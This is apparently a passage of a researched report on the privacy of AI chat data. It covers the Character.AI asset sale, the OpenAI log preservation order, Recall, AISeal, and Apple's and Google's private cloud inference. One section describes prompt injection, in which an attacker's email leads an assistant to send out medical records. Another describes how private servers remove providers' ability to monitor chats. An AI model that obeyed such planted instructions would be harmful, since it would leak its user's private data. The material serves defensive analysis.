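Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 1 with a bid of more than $32 million, over three times its opening offer. It would get the brand, the website and apps, the AI models, and the accounts and chat histories of adult users. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Disney would pay $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

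None of this is final yet. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and Character.AI expects to complete both deals around the end of the month.

Excluding children's accounts addresses the most serious objection, but only for children whose age the company knows. A 15-year-old who entered a false birth year may still count as an adult. The new owner would also still receive the chats from roughly 19 million American accounts.

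Jones argues that Character.AI may also have built its models from data it had no right to use, and that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether this happened. If the company trained a model on children's chats, leaving the chats out of the sale doesn't remove what the model learned from them.

It's also unclear whether the buyer will have to keep the old privacy promises. Character.AI says in a press release that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but that is much weaker than a contractual duty. Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that the old policy would bind the buyer until users agreed to a new one. The attorneys general read the original contract as freeing the buyer from that policy. The judge could settle this by requiring the buyer to keep the old promises as part of the sale order.

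There is a reasonable case for moving the chats. Character.AI says users will be able to keep their characters and histories, and someone who has spent a year on a story with a character might be upset to lose it. Saubestre thinks the company should at least have to ask each customer first. Most people who have stopped using the app would never answer, so their chats would not be moved. The archive would be worth less to the buyer, but that seems like the right result for people who may not remember having an account.

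This threat depends on where the company stores the text after the model responds. If Character.AI had kept the histories only on users' phones, it would have had a customer list to sell but no conversations. It could have done this without a local model, because a server can answer a request and then delete it. Server designs that keep no data, such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute, also try to stop the operator from reading the request. An app with a local model can still upload every conversation for storage.

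### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted to check how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. This included conversations deleted by users, most of whom had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

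The order applied to free accounts and the main paid plans for individuals, but not to the Enterprise and Edu plans for large organizations and universities. One user asked to intervene in the case to protect his privacy, and the judge refused. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but it had to keep the chats it had already saved under the order.

The dispute then turned to how many conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later wanted to search that sample and hand over only the relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. On November 7, 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and in December she rejected its request to reconsider. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on January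 5, 2026.

Users had some protection, because OpenAI first had to remove names and other identifying details, and a court order limits who on the publishers' side can see the chats and how they can use them. This is very different from selling an archive to an unknown buyer. But a conversation can identify someone without containing their name. If it included a hospital letter with a rare disease, a small town and the date of an operation, a neighbor could work out who the patient was. If one conversation in a thousand were like this (a made-up share), the sample would contain 20,000 of them.

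Courts can also demand data from a personal device. An order for someone's laptop usually concerns a person involved in the case, who knows about it and can hire a lawyer to object, which most ChatGPT users couldn't do. But a local archive can hurt people who do end up in court. In a divorce, the other side's lawyer might ask for months of Recall screenshots, which wouldn't exist if the owner had never turned Recall on.

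### A chat app that left its database open

In January 2026, a security researcher found that he could access roughly 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, according to 404 Media. The app gives people access to models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its developer, Codeway, had misconfigured the database's access rules. The exposed chats included requests for help with suicide and making drugs. Codeway fixed the error within hours of hearing from the researcher, but someone else may have found it earlier.

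The model providers' security didn't protect these conversations, because the app kept its own copy. Someone who had read OpenAI's privacy policy and then used its model through this app was relying on a different company, possibly without realizing it.

An attacker who wanted to collect the same conversations from 25 million phones would have to break into the phones one by one or find a flaw that works on nearly all of them. Such flaws are rare and expensive, and criminals and governments tend to save them for valuable targets. A flaw in the vendor's update system would be worse, because an attacker could use it to reach every phone at once. Still, attacks like these are much less likely to expose most people's chats than a careless setting on a server is.

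### Recall's unprotected database

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 as a main feature of its new Copilot+ PCs and stressed that the screenshots would stay on the computer. Security researchers soon found that Recall kept the text it read from the screen in an ordinary, searchable database. Windows disk encryption protects a stolen laptop that is switched off, but it doesn't hide files from programs running after the owner has signed in. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft security analyst, warned that malware could copy months of someone's activity in seconds. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool called TotalRecall that extracted the data.

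Microsoft gave up its plan to turn Recall on by default, and then postponed the June release. In September 2024 it described a redesign:

1. Recall is off until the owner turns it on, and the owner can uninstall it.
2. The computer encrypts the screenshots and the search database, with keys that a security chip protects.
3. Software that handles the decrypted data runs in an enclave, an area of memory that the rest of Windows can't read.
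4. The owner has to sign in with Windows Hello, which uses a face, fingerprint or PIN, before searching.
5. A filter tries to leave out passwords, card numbers and similar details.

Microsoft released this version to the public in April 2025. In a test by The Register that year, the filter recognized some payment pages and passwords, but Recall saved others when the page or document didn't label them clearly.

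Hagenah returned to Recall and published a new tool in April 2026. He found the enclave itself solid, but Recall has to pass the decrypted screenshots to an ordinary Windows program to show them to the owner, and they were vulnerable there. Malware running under the owner's account could wait for the owner to open Recall and then take the data from that program, without administrator rights.

Microsoft decided that this wasn't a vulnerability, arguing that the access was consistent with Recall's intended protections and that a time limit on each session reduces the damage. Microsoft has a point, since Windows generally doesn't protect a user's programs from each other, and malware with this much access could take its own screenshots anyway. But those screenshots would only capture what happens after the malware arrives. If a virus scanner removed it after three days, it would have three days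 of activity from its own screenshots, compared with about 93 days if it could also read three months of Recall history.

Malware also threatens chats stored on a server, because people stay signed in to hosted services on their own computers. In 2023, the security company Group-IB reported that criminals were trading saved ChatGPT logins from more than 100,000 infected devices. Moving a chat history from a server to the device therefore adds less malware risk than it may seem. Recall exposes more to malware than either kind of chat history because it records everything else on the screen, including things the owner never meant to save.

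### AISeal, a protected vault on Android

An assistant that connects someone's emails, messages and calendar needs an index of all of them, which would be very useful to a thief. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes Android on-device AI seal, or AISeal, which Google introduced in October 2026 to hold this kind of data behind a stronger barrier on Android phones.

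AISeal runs in a protected virtual machine, which is like a second, smaller computer inside the phone with its own memory. A program called pKVM runs beneath Android and stops it from reading that memory. Ang and Jiang say the design should keep the data secret even if an attacker takes over all of Android, which is much harder to defend against than one malicious app.

They describe three kinds of software that could share this vault:

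| Part | What it does in the vault | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected database | Stores and indexes personal data in encrypted form | Uses Google's AppSearch as a reference version; phone makers can use their own |
| Local inference | Runs a language model on that data | Planned, through future integration with AICore |
| AI agents | Combine the data with the model to carry out tasks | Depend on the planned local inference |

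Once all of this works, an assistant could look up appointments and summarize them inside the vault, and only the finished answer would leave it. Until then, an assistant that uses a language model to read text from the database presumably has to send that text to a model outside the vault, where an attacker who controls Android could read it.

The evidence for pKVM's security is fairly strong. Google reports that it reached SESIP Level 5, a security certification. SecurityWeek says this level means evaluators judge a system resistant to skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge. The certificate covers only pKVM, so it doesn't show that the newer software on top of it is free of mistakes.

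Even a perfect vault would not protect the email app's own copy of the emails, or the assistant's answer once the phone shows it on an ordinary screen. Hagenah found the same problem in Recall. AISeal should be most useful for protecting the connections an assistant has worked out, for example that a hospital letter, a pharmacy receipt and three canceled meetings all relate to the same illness. An attacker with access only to the separate apps would have to work out those connections again.

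### Partners and employers

Encryption doesn't help much against someone who knows the PIN. Recall requires a face or fingerprint during setup but accepts a PIN later, and The Register's reporter used a PIN to open his screenshots from another computer through remote access software. A controlling partner who knows the PIN could look through weeks of messages, searches for a lawyer, or visits to a support group's website. Clearing the browser history wouldn't remove the screenshots.

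Recall also affects people who never turned it on. If someone sends a disappearing message to a friend who uses Recall, the friend's computer may keep a picture of it. Signal responded in May 2025 by blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default, so Recall captures only a blank window.

A hosted chatbot protects slightly better than an on-device one against a partner reading the chats. The user can log in from a friend's phone, delete the history, and sign out of every other device. But if the app is open on a shared tablet, anyone who picks it up can read the chats. An AISeal-style vault has the same limitation, because the assistant will answer whoever has unlocked the phone.

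Employers usually control both their employees' work computers and their work chatbot accounts. Microsoft removes Recall by default from computers that a company manages. The company can allow it, but each employee still has to turn it on, and Microsoft gives administrators no way to view the screenshots. An employer can still install other monitoring software. Some business chatbot plans also let a company export its employees' conversations, so an employee who asks the work chatbot about a medical letter may be showing it to the employer. Employees are usually safest using a personal device and a personal account.

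### A local assistant can still send data out

Besides the risk to stored data, an assistant that reads email and acts online can leak data even if its model runs on the phone.

Some tasks require an assistant to send personal information to other companies' servers, even if the model runs on the user's phone. To book a follow-up with a heart specialist, the assistant has to give the clinic a name, a date and probably a reason. If it searches the web for the specialist, the search company also receives the query.

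The more serious problem is prompt injection, in which text that the assistant reads contains instructions from somebody else. A language model receives its user's request and the content of an email as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from anyone else's. Suppose an attacker sends an email asking the assistant to find recent medical results and send them to an outside address. When the owner later asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant reads the attacker's email and may follow its instructions. The attacker doesn't need to install anything on the phone or break any encryption, because the assistant already has permission to read the results and send messages.

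Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out, wherever the model runs. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security demonstrated an attack using this combination on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a hosted assistant for office work. A single email could make it leak information from a user's files without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said it hadn't affected any customers.

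A local assistant might be harder to defend. Its smaller model may be easier to fool, although that depends on the training. Each phone also has only its own copy of a malicious email, which is a weakness shared by scam call detection.

AISeal could help by limiting what leaves the vault, since Google wants to release only the intended answer. That works well for a summary on the owner's screen. It's harder when the task is to send an email, because the software has to determine whether the owner wanted that particular message. *Android's Agentic Future* lists "explicit user control" among Google's principles for assistants that fill in forms or operate apps. For example, an assistant could show the owner each message and its recipient before sending it.

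People who have to approve 30 actions a day will start tapping "yes" without reading, so confirmations work best when reserved for steps that send private data somewhere new. The surest protection is to deny the assistant access to private data, exposure to unfamiliar content, or the ability to send data out. An assistant that summarizes hospital letters doesn't need to send email, and one that browses unfamiliar websites doesn't need to read the letters. These limits make the assistant less convenient, since the owner has to copy appointments from the letters into the calendar by hand.

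## Private Cloud Compute, servers built so that Apple cannot read requests

The largest models need a server, and the company that runs an ordinary server gets a readable copy of every request. Apple's Private Cloud Compute is meant to run large models on servers without giving Apple a readable copy of the requests.

People may use Private Cloud Compute more often than they realize. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) lists which features of macOS 15.4 relied on it. The Mac proofread and rewrote text locally, but when the user asked it to summarize something, such as a hospital letter, it sent the text to Apple's servers. The operating system made this choice without telling the user, and no setting restricted it to local models.

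### What happens to a request

Since a server has to read the letter to summarize it, Apple limits which servers can decrypt it and what they can do with it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2024, describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. The phone proves to Apple that it may use the service and receives a supply of single-use tokens that don't identify it.
2. It asks for a server. A load balancer, which spreads work across the data center, offers a small group that are probably free.
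3. Each server presents an attestation, a signed record of exactly what software it is running. The phone compares this with a public log of approved software and rejects any server that doesn't match.
4. The phone encrypts the letter with keys that only the approved servers in the group can use.
5. It sends the encrypted letter through a relay that another company operates. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the letter. Apple's servers get the letter but not the address.
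6. One server decrypts the letter, writes the summary, returns it and deletes both.

The phone checks the server before sending anything, which an ordinary app can't do. If Apple added a program that saved requests, the server's attestation would change, and phones would not send requests to that server until the new software was in the public log.

Encryption can't ensure that a server deletes user data after processing it, so deletion depends on software. Apple has added two precautions in case that software fails. The server encrypts its disk with a key that its security chip replaces at every restart and never saves, so nobody can read data left on the disk from before the restart. The server also regularly clears the memory areas that handle user data.

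In most data centers, engineers can log in to a faulty server to fix it. They might accidentally copy private data while doing so, and criminals try to steal their logins. Apple left remote login, debugging tools and general-purpose logging out of its Private Cloud Compute servers. Only measurements that Apple has specified in advance can leave the server. The disadvantage is that engineers can't look at the request that made a server crash.

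An attacker who took over one server might want to direct a particular person's requests to it. But the load balancer has no name or address to identify that person's requests, and each phone encrypts its request for only a few servers. The attacker would have to take over a large part of the system to be likely to intercept that person's requests, and Apple expects that somebody would notice.

### Tokens that Apple can check but not trace

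Apple uses blind signatures to turn away devices that aren't entitled to the service without learning which device sent which request. The device disguises a number, Apple signs the disguised number, and the device removes the disguise. The signature stays valid for the original number, which Apple has never seen.

As an example with small numbers, suppose Apple signs a number by raising it to the 7th power and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it and dividing by 33. The remainder should be the number Apple signed.

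The phone picks 4 as its token and 8 as the secret number that disguises it. It cubes 8, multiplies the result by 4 to get 2,048, divides that by 33, and sends Apple the remainder, 2. Apple signs the 2 and returns 29. To remove the disguise, the phone finds the number that it can multiply by 8 to get a remainder of 29 after dividing by 33. That number is 16, since 8 times 16 is 128. Later the phone presents 4 and 16. Cubing 16 gives 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. This matches the token, so the signature is valid. Apple saw only 2 and 29 when it signed the token. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can forge a signature.

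### What outsiders have checked

Apple promised to publish the software for every version of the system it deploys. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, researchers can run that software on a Mac with 16 GB of memory, using demonstration models. Apple has published the source code of some important parts and pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

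Apple can take up to 90 days to publish a software version after entering it in the log. A version that broke Apple's privacy promises could therefore run for weeks before outsiders could examine it. But Apple can't delete the log entry without leaving a trace, so running such a version would be a large risk.

Dittmar and colleagues examined the system without Apple's help. They found that Apple's devices follow the published procedure and that earlier requests didn't affect later answers, as one would expect if the servers keep nothing. They also found some flaws. Servers accepted the same "single-use" token two to five times. Some data attached to the tokens could reveal which requests came from the same device, although only the server that processes a request receives all the data needed to do this. The servers also skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published code.

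None of this let the researchers read anyone else's requests. The skipped check is still a little worrying, because someone who had read only the source code would have assumed the servers performed it. Apple acknowledged the findings and clarified its documentation, but didn't change the procedure or the checks.

Dittmar and colleagues also object that Apple doesn't offer reproducible builds, which would let researchers build a program from its source code and confirm that it is identical to the one Apple runs. Apple publishes only part of the source code, so researchers have to take the finished programs apart, which is slow.

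The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined how Apple prepares the servers, and its *Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) concludes that Apple's controls over this process were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. Each server must pass five checks before it gets the certificate that phones look for, and people from three separate Apple teams must take part in issuing that certificate. The firm gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of the AI services.

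### The move to Google's data centers

Until June 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on servers Apple built around its own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* then announced that some of the work would run on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. The change applies to AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the model for the hardest tasks.

Apple says its requirements haven't changed. The servers must keep no data from requests, give staff no special access, make individual users hard to target and let outsiders verify all of this. But the hardware is very different. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) lists Intel processors and Nvidia Blackwell chips, both of which can isolate data while processing it, and Google's Titan security chip.

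Apple can no longer inspect every server as it leaves the factory, so it keeps a tamper-evident register of all the Google hardware in the system. For parts that could leak user data, attestation must use security hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest or careless chip maker shouldn't be able to fool the phone alone. Apple still controls the software, and its devices won't send data to a server running anything Apple hasn't approved. Apple and Google developed the underlying software as open source so that others can inspect it.

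However, Apple said that the Google servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer. People who tried the preview were therefore using a system that still lacked some protections, and Apple didn't specify which ones in the announcement.

By late 2026, outsiders seem to have verified much less about the Google servers than about Apple's own. Dittmar and colleagues finished their tests in March, and EY's review covers the period up to April, so neither includes the Google servers. Apple promised to publish all the programs and to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, but no independent test appears to have been published yet. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* noted in June that until Apple opened the arrangement to inspection, its security rested largely on the company's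 word, which still seems about right. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher at the University of Michigan, told the magazine that most consumers can't inspect code, but that publishing specifications at least lets experts test Apple's claims.

Apple has expanded its security guide since then. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates a large revision to July 7 and lists among the additions a "Multi-Turn Agent" for conversations, with "bounded cross-request state". This suggests that a server can now keep some data between one message and the next. Users will want that, because a follow-up question about an abbreviation in a hospital letter makes no sense without the letter. But Apple originally promised to delete everything once it had returned a response. It would be useful for researchers to test how long the server keeps data from a conversation and what causes that data to be deleted.

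### Google's version and an open standard

Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It first used the system on Pixel 10 phones to offer timely suggestions through Magic Cue and to summarize recordings, and has since added scam detection in Google Messages. Yagnik (2025) says in *Private AI Compute* that no one but the user can access the data, "not even Google".

Google's design resembles Apple's. The servers keep data only as long as they need it to process a request, administrators can't log in, and relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly hide the phone's address. The biggest difference is who checks the servers. An Apple device checks each server against a public log, whereas a Google phone encrypts its request with a key it already trusts, and Google's internal systems decide which servers may use the matching key to decrypt it.

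Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that Google publishes a digest of each server program, a short code that changes if the program changes. A digest lets people detect a change but doesn't show what the program does. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations.

Google also hired the security company NCC Group to review the system. Ten consultants spent 100 working days on it. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, report three main problems:

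- Someone watching when requests enter and leave the relay might be able to identify a user under certain conditions. The auditors rated this hard to exploit. Google replied that so many people use the system at once that matching a request to a person is difficult.
- An attacker could overload parts of the system and lock out legitimate users, which wouldn't expose anyone's data.
- The procedure for setting up an encrypted connection didn't verify a complete record of its own steps, which might allow various attacks. Google was working on a fix.

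The auditors had no direct access to the servers, so they watched over a shared screen while Google made three programs crash. None saved a copy of its memory, but developers could still see the error messages. Google said its software removes user data from these messages, but acknowledged that it can't rule out bugs. The review didn't cover the phone apps or the AMD-based platform that isolates many of the servers.

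Anderson and colleagues think the system protects users well against a rogue employee. Their most important conclusion, however, is that Google could still expose user data if it decided to do so as an organization, for example by having its internal systems approve a server that copies requests. The claim that "not even Google" can access the data is therefore too strong. They add that some power of this kind is unavoidable, and that they know of no commercially reasonable protection Google has left out.

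Companies that don't make phones may want something similar. The Cloud Security Alliance's introduction to OpenPCC, an open standard for private cloud inference with any AI model, argues that the only way to guarantee that nobody can subpoena, steal or train on people's prompts is not to store them. A company that adopts the standard could still make mistakes in its own servers, so each service would need its own audit, and none seem to have been published yet.

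### Monitoring depends on who can read the text

A provider can lose the ability to monitor conversations even when the model runs on a server, though people often treat this loss as a consequence of running models locally. Private Cloud Compute's largest model runs in a Google data center, on the kind of chips that many hosted models use, yet nobody at Apple or Google is supposed to be able to review a conversation.

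| | A company can read the text | No company can read the text |
|---|---|---|
| Model on a server | ChatGPT: OpenAI can review chats, ban accounts and alert the police | Private Cloud Compute: a filter can refuse a request, but nobody can review it |
| Model on the device | An app that uploads every chat: its developer can review them | Ollama on a home computer: nobody outside can review anything |

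OpenAI's employees could debate whether to report the Tumbler Ridge account because they could read what the user had typed. If she had sent the same messages to a model on Private Cloud Compute, a filter might have blocked the replies, but no employee would have seen the messages. In that respect, it would have made little difference whether the model ran on her own device or in a data center.

Apple's inability to see what people ask its server models matters more now that it lets other developers use them. Someone who can only press a "summarize" button has few ways to cause harm, but an app that sends its own prompts gives people more.

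### The abuse controls that remain

Apple and Google can still control who uses the service and how much, and software inside the protected servers can still refuse requests.

Apple and Google both require a genuine device, which stops someone from opening 1,000 accounts with invented names. Google's phones leave the factory with a certificate, and Google can revoke the later certificates it issues based on that one.

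Rate limits work without anyone reading the requests. In tests by Dittmar and colleagues, one device credential allowed about 1,000 requests a day. A second limit could disable a credential for one to two months, and once did so after only 400 requests in a day. The group that used Claude for espionage sent several requests per second at its peak. At three per second, it would have used up a credential's daily allowance in less than six minutes. It could have bought more devices, but that would have taken money and effort. Rate limits don't stop someone who asks only five questions about planning an attack.

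Google runs its guardrail models inside the protected servers, where they check answers against its policies and look for copyrighted material. Apple mentions guardrail models but doesn't say where they run. A guardrail model can block an answer, but the user can reword the question and try again without any employee noticing the repeated attempts.

The phone includes its longer-lived credential inside each encrypted request, and Apple has said that it could use the credential against abuse in future but doesn't yet. A server could, for example, block a credential after 20 dangerous requests. Apple would first have to turn on the signature check that the researchers found inactive. It could then ban a device without learning who owned it or what they had typed, but it couldn't warn the police because it wouldn't know whom to name.

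Such a system would also send a small amount of information about private requests out of the protected server. Governments might ask Apple to count other kinds of requests too, and a similar concern was the main objection to Apple's plan for scanning photos. Google's use of anonymous statistics carries less risk. The statistics could show how often a filter blocks something, which would help Google improve the filter, without revealing which users triggered it.

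### Capability, corrections and copying

Private cloud servers can run more capable models than a phone can. Apple's largest model reportedly comes from a version of Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American, which cites Bloomberg. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 600 GB, 50 times the memory of a 12 GB phone.

Apple can also correct a server model without waiting for users to install an update. It has to put new software in the public log first, but that shouldn't take weeks. Finding faults is harder. Apple can't read the conversations on its servers, so it depends on its own tests and on complaints, as it does with the model on the phone.

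The weights stay on servers, but a rival could still try to distill the model by training its own on the answers. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day per device, 100 devices could collect a million answers in ten days. Apple might notice 100 credentials reaching their limit every day, but unlike the provider of an ordinary hosted model, it couldn't read the requests.

### Who users still have to trust

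The chip has to work on readable text, so its designer could in theory build in a way to copy that text. Some mathematical methods avoid this problem by computing on data that stays encrypted. But Anderson and colleagues say that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle. They expect users to have to trust the hardware maker for the foreseeable future.

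Users of Apple's own servers mostly have to trust Apple, which designs the chips and issues the certificates that phones use to identify genuine servers. With the Google servers, users also have to trust Intel, Nvidia and Google. Involving more companies makes it harder for one to cheat alone, but it also adds products that might have flaws. In August 2026 or later, Google Cloud (2026) announced a vulnerability in the firmware behind Intel's isolation feature and said a fix was in progress. The notice doesn't mention Private Cloud Compute, so it isn't clear whether the flaw affected Apple's users. Apple had said in June that it doesn't rely on such features alone, but also restricts and publishes the software around them.

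Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early review by a security company, calls Apple's design far better than many others. It also notes that Apple would break its promise to keep nothing from requests if it trained models on them, because training retains data. Apple says that it doesn't use private personal data or user interactions to train these models.

Court and government orders are a harder problem. An order like the one that made OpenAI preserve deleted chats couldn't recover old conversations from Private Cloud Compute, because Apple doesn't keep them. But a government could order Apple to run new software that saves conversations. Phones would send requests to servers running that software only once it was in the public log, and Apple couldn't remove the entry unnoticed. Apple could still comply in secret for up to about three months before it had to publish the program or break its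 promise to do so. After that, the change would stay secret only if no researcher was still checking.
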